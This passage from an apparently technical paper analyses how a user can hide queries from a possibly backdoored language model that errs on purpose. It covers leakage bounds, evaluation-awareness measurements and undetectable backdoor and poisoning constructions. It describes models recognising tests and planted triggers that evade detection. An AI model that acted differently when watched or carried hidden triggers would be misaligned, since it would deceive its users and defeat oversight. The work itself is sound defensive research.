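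Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until the hidden state matches. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the hidden states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last hidden state is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it alone to future work.

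A corrector therefore cannot rely on the network to erase traces of the original wording. But the theorem does not show that the network uses every difference, since two hidden states can differ by too little to affect the answer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that these models are invertible only for restricted sets of inputs, not in the strict mathematical sense.

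The result does not undermine exact hiding either, because it concerns the text that the model receives. If a corrector hides 37 by sending 85, the hidden states identify 85, but 85 alone gives no information about 37.

### A leakage budget for the drug question

Paraphrasing combined with random patient details hides everything about a question except its meaning. Suppose the queries reveal a fact that is true for a share p of ordinary questions, and the model's error rate on ordinary questions is e. Its error rate on the queries is then at most e/p, so voting over fresh queries works if e is below p/2.

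The fractions in the table are assumed for illustration only: one question in five asks whether someone may take a drug, one in 100 concerns a disease of the nerves or muscles, one in 1,000 concerns myasthenia gravis, and one in 50,000 concerns both myasthenia gravis and ciprofloxacin. The last column gives the number of random labelled questions that the model must answer without a mistake for 95% confidence that e is below the limit.

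| What the query reveals | Assumed p | Voting works if e is below | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may take a drug or not | 1 in 5 | 10% | 29 |
| A nerve or muscle disease | 1 in 100 | 0.5% | about 600 |
| Myasthenia gravis | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| Myasthenia gravis and ciprofloxacin | 1 in 50,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The paraphrase with a random patient belongs in the last row. If the model's error rate is 0.0005%, a query fails at most 25% of the time, and a vote over 11 fresh paraphrases at most 3.4%. If the error rate is 0.002% or more, Eve can make the model wrong on every question about this combination, so hiding the wording and the patient doesn't help.

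For a model that errs on 5% of questions, the query could reveal only a fact shared by more than one question in ten. None of the methods above hides that much. Doing so would require turning the doctor's question into a random question about drugs, then recovering the answer to the original from the answer to the random one. No rule of medicine relates the answers in this way.

The user could instead measure the error rate among questions that share the revealed fact. If that fact is myasthenia gravis alone, this might take a few hundred labelled questions. If the questions also reveal ciprofloxacin, labelling them requires finding out whether these patients may take the drug, which makes asking the model unnecessary.

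### Questions with an algebraic core

Exact hiding is possible when the difficult part of a question is a calculation with a known self-reduction. Suppose a patient weighs 37 kg and needs 58 mg of a drug per kilogram. The difficult part is 37 × 58, and the rest of the text need not reach the model.

The product is less than the prime 10,007, so its remainder modulo 10,007 is the product itself. The four-product corrector can therefore find the dose, 2,146 mg, by using a fresh session for each query.

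Each session receives a uniformly random pair of numbers and no patient, drug or dose. This protects against every error set that is small under the uniform distribution, including one that Eve designed for this patient. The user has to measure the error rate on random products modulo 10,007, because a model's accuracy on word problems is weak evidence of it. A calculator is more sensible for a single product, but the same approach works for larger calculations, such as products of large matrices.

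In principle, the question about ciprofloxacin can be written as algebra, using a table with a row for each disease and a column for each drug. An entry is 1 where the drug is unsafe and 0 where it is safe. Looking up an entry is the same as multiplying the table by two lists of numbers, one with a single 1 marking the disease and the other with a single 1 marking the drug. The four-product split can hide both lists by breaking each into two random lists that add up to it modulo a prime. A program that stores the table could answer the resulting queries, but a language model that learned about drugs from text could not, because each query is about a random mixture of all diseases and all drugs, which has no medical meaning.

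Whoever translates the question into algebra also sees it. If Eve's model does the translation, it can recognise the patient and return 37 × 85 instead of 37 × 58. The corrector would then hide both factors perfectly and compute a dose of 3,145 mg, almost 50% more than the patient needs. The user therefore has to translate the question herself or trust a local program to do it. If that program mistranslates 2% of questions and the vote over products fails 1.6 times in a million, the overall guarantee is only 98%, and it applies only to a typical question. For a particular patient, the translation could be wrong every time, and more rounds of voting would not correct it.

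## Testing whether the model itself can tell the queries apart

A corrector can hide the patient's dose calculation exactly, but not the question about ciprofloxacin. Imperfect hiding might still be enough if the model can't tell the queries apart. A user who relies on imperfect hiding replaces the random-error assumption with an assumption about what the model can compute.

### A limit on what the model can compute

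As before, the model's error rate on ordinary inputs, drawn from D, is e. Let Qₓ be the distribution of a single query the corrector makes for the target x. A decision rule takes an input and returns yes or no. Its *gap* is how much more often it returns yes on queries from Qₓ than on inputs from D. We assume that, for every target x, no decision rule the model can compute has a gap above a. The assumption covers rules that use x or a secret key, because whoever built the model may have stored either in its weights.

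The model computes its decision to err from the query, so the assumption covers that decision rule. If the model decides to err on a fraction i of ordinary inputs, it decides to err on at most a fraction i + a of the queries for x. For example, if i is 0.5% and a is 2%, the upper bound is 2.5%. The bound based on total variation distance has the same form, but a can be far smaller than that distance because a excludes differences that the model can't compute.

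The same does not hold for honest mistakes, because the corresponding rule would have to return yes exactly when the model's answer is wrong, and determining that may require computing f.

For example, let N be the product of two large secret primes. A quick test rules out some numbers as squares modulo N. Half of the rest are squares, and cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently tell them from the others without knowing the primes. Suppose f(y) is "yes" if y is a square, D contains one square in 1,000, and the program always answers "no", so its error rate is 0.1%. A corrector multiplies the target by the square of a random number, which turns any square into a random square. If the target is a square, the program answers every query wrongly. No efficient rule separates these queries from ordinary inputs, so a is close to 0, but the error rate rises from 0.1% to 100%.

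For some functions, mistakes are easy to recognise. For example, anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors. The model could then compute whether a given input is in its error set, so the error rate on the corrector's queries is at most e + a. But the user can check these answers too, and so has less need of a corrector.

### The combined bound

The measured error rate e is the sum of i and the rate h of honest mistakes, assuming that the model does give a wrong answer whenever it decides to. Suppose honest mistakes are more frequent on the queries for x than on ordinary inputs by at most g. A query then gets a wrong answer with probability at most

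(i + a) + (h + g) = e + a + g,

and a round of k queries fails with probability at most k(e + a + g). The user doesn't need to know how e divides into intended errors and honest mistakes, but does need limits on both a and g.

The *balanced accuracy* b of a rule is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of input. If a rule returns yes on 31% of the corrector's queries and on 25% of ordinary inputs, b is the average of 31% and 75%, or 53%. The gap is 2b − 1, here 6%. The table shows the bounds for a corrector with four queries per round, e = 1% and g = 0.

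| Best balanced accuracy | Gap a | One round | Vote over 11 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4% | 1.6 in a million |
| 51% | 2% | 12% | 0.08% |
| 53% | 6% | 28% | 5.8% |
| 55% | 10% | 44% | 34% |
| 56% | 12% | 52% | no guarantee |

If the model guesses right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, the bound on the vote's failure probability rises from 1.6 in a million to 5.8%. A user of this corrector therefore needs a model that is almost completely unable to tell the queries apart.

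An extra 2% of honest mistakes does as much harm as an extra 2% in a. The user can estimate g by running the corrector on targets with known answers that seem about as difficult as x. However, an opponent who chooses x may pick it from an area where the model has learned little. If a model has never learned that ciprofloxacin is dangerous in myasthenia gravis, it may answer every paraphrase of the doctor's question wrongly even if it isn't answering strategically.

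### Running the test

The user first fixes two distributions for each target. The first is the corrector's queries for that target, as the model would receive them, one at a time. The second is the inputs on which the user measures e. For the ciprofloxacin question, random medical questions would be a poor choice for the second distribution, because any model can distinguish them from paraphrases about one drug and one disease, so a would be close to 1. The user would have to measure e on other people's questions about the same drug and disease, and compare the paraphrases with those questions.

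The easiest test is to ask a copy of the model which kind of input it has received. The prompt should include the target and the corrector's method, since the builder of a strategic program may know both. The wording of the question also matters. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. For each model, Li and colleagues therefore tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the best.

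A strategic model could also answer such questions dishonestly. According to Li and colleagues, nobody has tested whether models answer them honestly.

The user can get around this by training *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's hidden states (activations) as input. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six models with public weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other stated that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction along which they could score any other prompt.

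The score's AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random test prompt and a random real one in the right order, was above 0.7 at the best layer of each network. Guessing gives 0.5. Yet when the models answered prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's written responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test. A separate study, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that probes for a 70-billion-parameter model also worked on real-world prompts.

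A probe can detect information that the model never uses. For a guarantee, it is safer to count this information anyway, because a later prompt or further training might lead the model to use it. Heidari and colleagues also added the probe direction to the activations of four models as the models generated text. This raised a score for mentions of being tested, measured on a scale from 0 to 3. The maximum increase ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points depending on the model, so the direction can influence a model's output.

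The most demanding step is to fine-tune (further train) a copy of the model on correctly labelled queries and ordinary inputs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that even a simple rule can take many examples to learn. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it satisfied the rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Kaneko fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to recognise inputs that satisfied the rule. With 100 examples of such inputs, the models' balanced accuracy was between 51% and 59%. With 1,000 it was between 67% and 79%, and with 10,000 between 85% and 93%. A user who stopped at 100 examples might have concluded that the two kinds of input were nearly indistinguishable.

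A dishonest supplier could also sabotage this step. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. If the copy's weights do not change at all during fine-tuning, the user should instead train a different model that is at least as capable.

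After trying many questions, probes and fine-tuned copies, the user takes the rule with the highest balanced accuracy b. Both a and the total variation distance are at least 2b − 1. The best of many rules looks good partly by luck, so the user should measure b on inputs that weren't used in the search. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 samples. The gap depends on two such rates, so its error can reach 0.02. With four queries per round, that error alone can add as much as 8 percentage points to the bound for a round. Cutting the error to a tenth would take 100 times as many samples. The samples are easy to collect because the user knows where each input came from and doesn't need the correct answer to any of them.

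A balanced accuracy well below 50% is as bad as one well above it, because reversing the answers of a rule that is right 40% of the time gives a rule that is right 60% of the time. The user should also run a positive control by adding a faint artificial mark to the queries and checking that the procedure finds it.

The last step is to remove cues other than the query's content and repeat the tests. If the corrector sends 44 queries within a second from a new account, the model may recognise them whatever they contain. Account names, timing, system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and formatting should match those of the inputs on which the user measures e. The simplest way to do this is to mix labelled ordinary inputs with the corrector's queries in random order and send them all through the same channel, each in a fresh session.

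The writer's style is harder to remove. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tested than transcripts by GPT or Gemini models did. The difference remained even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. So if a language model paraphrases the corrector's queries, its style may distinguish them from ordinary questions. The user could pass every ordinary question through the same paraphraser, but would then have to measure e on the paraphrased questions.

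### Why an average over targets is not enough

Suppose a corrector sends x to the model unchanged. If a user draws thousands of targets from D and pools the resulting queries, they follow D exactly, so no rule can distinguish them from ordinary inputs. For any single target, however, the query is always x, and a rule that compares the input with x can distinguish it from a draw from D almost perfectly. A paraphraser can also pass a pooled test, because pooling hides how each query depends on its target.

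Testing each target separately and averaging the results does not help either. If a corrector hides 9,999 of 10,000 targets perfectly and reveals the other, the average gap is at most 0.01%. A test of 1,000 random targets misses the exposed one about 90% of the time, but an opponent who knows the corrector's method can choose it. Random targets are especially unlikely to include backdoored inputs because, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out, an undetectable backdoor must affect a vanishingly small share of D, or the model's accuracy would reveal it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* similarly argues that simulated deployment works well for measuring how often a model misbehaves in normal use, but that stress tests remain necessary for capturing rare risks.

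The user can instead test the particular target that matters, because the test doesn't require knowing f(x). Testing many targets takes more samples. For 1,000 targets, each with its own best rule, the user has to estimate 2,000 rates. Estimating them all to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 56,000 samples per rate, or 113 million in total. The result still doesn't cover a target that the opponent later picks from outside the list.

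### How finely current models discriminate

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can tell a corrector's queries apart. The closest measurements are of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, and they show how small a difference a model can detect. Evaluation awareness does not in itself threaten a corrector. If the user's accuracy measurements and the corrector's queries both look like tests, a model that behaves well in tests answers both correctly.

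Needham and colleagues (2025) built the first large benchmark for this, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUROC on it was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. Li and colleagues' own set has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The 12 models they tested on it scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest in its family, so later models may well do better.

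If no threshold on the score gives a gap above t, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so an AUROC of A implies a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The formula 2b − 1 does not convert an AUROC into a gap. An AUROC of 0.76 implies a gap of at least 0.31, and an AUROC of 0.89 implies a gap of at least 0.53. A gap of 0.53 would void the guarantee even for a corrector with one query per round, which requires e + a + g to be below one half.

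The transcripts in this benchmark differ in many ways, since the tests include exam-style questions and the real conversations include long coding sessions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. The researchers recorded real sessions in which their colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used Claude Code, a programming assistant, and summarised the tasks. They had a language model simulate the user and the computer's responses while the model under test worked on the same tasks. To make the simulation realistic, they copied Claude Code's tools and the pattern of its requests.

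When Souly and colleagues showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test, most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Choosing between two examples is easier than judging one alone, so the AUROC formula applies here too. It implies a total variation distance of at least 0.13 if the 62% is not a chance result. When the tasks were instead invented scenarios in which the model could sabotage safety research, the models identified the tests with high accuracy. Their explanations often described these situations as more sensitive than ordinary work.

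This suggests that models notice an unusual subject in a corrector's queries more easily than small differences in presentation. A query such as "Which effects of a drug are dangerous in myasthenia gravis?" would stand out among ordinary medical questions because of its subject, even if its wording were natural.

### When a test finds nothing

Each rule the user finds proves that a is at least as large as that rule's gap. The guarantee needs an upper limit on a, and a failed search does not provide one, because the supplier may have built a rule into the model using a secret that the user lacks.

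Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a bank buys a classifier for loan applications from a dishonest company. The company uses a digital signature scheme, where a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. It adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal decision if the signature is valid. To get a loan approved, the company changes a few insignificant details of the application so that they form a valid signature. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find any application on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This holds even for someone who can read the altered classifier's code, although the code might reveal that it checks signatures.

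A user could test the corrector on any number of ordinary applications without encountering one with a valid signature. If a customer then submits such an application and the corrector's queries preserve the signed details, the model can recognise every query, and a is close to 1 for that target. Testing the corrector on that application would expose the leak, because all the queries would share the same details.

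Another of their constructions plants a backdoor that no efficient procedure could find by examining the weights. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method that computes cosines of many random weighted sums of an input's entries and then learns only how to combine the cosines. An honest company draws the random weights from a normal distribution. A dishonest one draws them so that each weighted sum of a secret key's entries is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and so reverses the classification. Telling these weights from the honest company's is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe infeasible. However, anyone who sees an altered input and its original can copy the backdoor, because the difference between them is the key.

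In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 cosines. It was right on 68.8% of inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its predictions, while adding a random fake key reversed 48.9%, about the rate expected by chance. With a stricter setting for how close the sums must be to one half, the real key reversed at least 99.8%. None of their six statistical tests found a significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one.

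This makes the objection more practical, since a supplier needs no special cryptographic software. But the tests add little to the mathematical argument. Collins and colleagues expected sufficiently powerful tests to find some difference between two clean models with different random weights, but theirs found none. They also chose the model's size for convenience, without checking that the lattice problem is hard at that size. Their implementation uses a small model with one hidden layer, and nobody has shown that the method works for language models.

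None of this defeats a corrector whose queries follow D exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues, writing about backdoor removal, compare using such a corrector to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. The objection applies when the user relies on a test's failure to tell the queries apart instead of on exact hiding.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

Kaneko's argument narrows the range of attackers to whom the objection applies. It concerns *poisoning*, in which the attacker influences a model only through the labels of some training examples. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and trains the model to respond to triggers in a chosen way. If training succeeds, the model gives that response to new triggers and to few other inputs, so it can serve as a classifier for the rule. The training procedure has therefore learned the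 rule from labelled examples, and a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure to get an equally accurate classifier. If no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, then poisoning can't install that rule either.

In Kaneko's experiments, attackers and defenders did almost equally well. For the rule about one secret position, attackers reached a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94% with 10,000 triggers, and defenders reached 85% to 93%. A second rule multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results modulo 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. Neither side did better than 51% on new inputs, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. For three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, attackers reached 79% to 90% and defenders 80% to 88%.

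Kaneko's defenders need labelled examples of triggers, which are often difficult to get, but a user testing a corrector knows the method and the target x, and so can generate any number of queries for x and label them correctly. If someone poisoned the model's training data with labelled examples of these queries to teach it to recognise them, the user can repeat that training on a copy of the original model and should find a rule that works as well as the poisoner's. If the poisoner's rule applies only to some of the queries, the user's labels are a noisy version of the poisoner's, and finding the rule may take many more examples.

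The argument does not cover suppliers who write a rule directly into the model's weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or optimise the training inputs with a secret key. It therefore does not apply to either of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' constructions described above, or to Eve, who controls everything about the model she sells. Suppose Eve also supplies the software that writes the corrector's queries, and this software produces only lists that satisfy the rule with 16 secret weights. About half of ordinary lists satisfy this rule by chance. A model with the secret weights built in would have a gap of 50%, while fine-tuned copies would probably do no better than guessing. Sixteen weights are too few for secure cryptography, and another kind of algorithm might recover them, but Eve could use more.

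### Is the assumption workable?

The case for this test is strongest when the user knows how the model was made. Suppose a company trains a language model itself and worries that the model has learned to give wrong answers to certain people. Any rule the model uses came from training, since nobody has written a secret key into the weights, and a company that can afford to train the model can also afford to fine-tune copies of it on many queries. The comparison by Souly and colleagues suggests that, when the subject matter is the same, careful preparation can leave recent models doing little better than guessing.

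The user can also choose a corrector that tolerates some leakage. Paraphrasing takes only one query per round, so if e is 1%, a is 13% and g is 0, each query fails at most 14% of the time, and a vote over 11 fresh paraphrases fails at most 0.18% of the time. The 13% is the lowest distance consistent with the 62% result, and the true gap could be larger for another model or task. The 0.18% bound also requires e to be 1% among other people's questions about the same drug and disease.

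In some cases, a cryptographic proof can replace the test. If a corrector for multiplication takes its random numbers from a secure pseudorandom generator and chooses the seed after the model is fixed, no efficient rule can distinguish its queries from truly random ones, not even one with a secret key built in. The proof also covers honest mistakes, because multiplication is easy to compute. But the user gains little, because multiplication already allows exact hiding with truly random numbers.

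One argument against relying on such a test is that the assumption must hold for every target, but the user can test only some, and an opponent may choose x after the test. A supplier can also build in a rule that no feasible search will find. This takes effort and has so far worked only in particular constructions, but a user who buys a model because the supplier has more expertise cannot rule it out. The assumption also has to hold for the model's full abilities, including long chains of reasoning before it answers, so each new model needs a new test. Even a perfect result would leave g unknown, and for questions such as the one about ciprofloxacin, mistakes the model makes from ignorance may be a greater danger than deliberate ones.

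A company can therefore reasonably use the assumption as a working hypothesis if it trained the model itself, tests the targets it cares about and can tolerate a gap of several percentage points. The assumption is a poor basis for trusting a model from Eve, because she can choose both the rule and the target with the test in mind.
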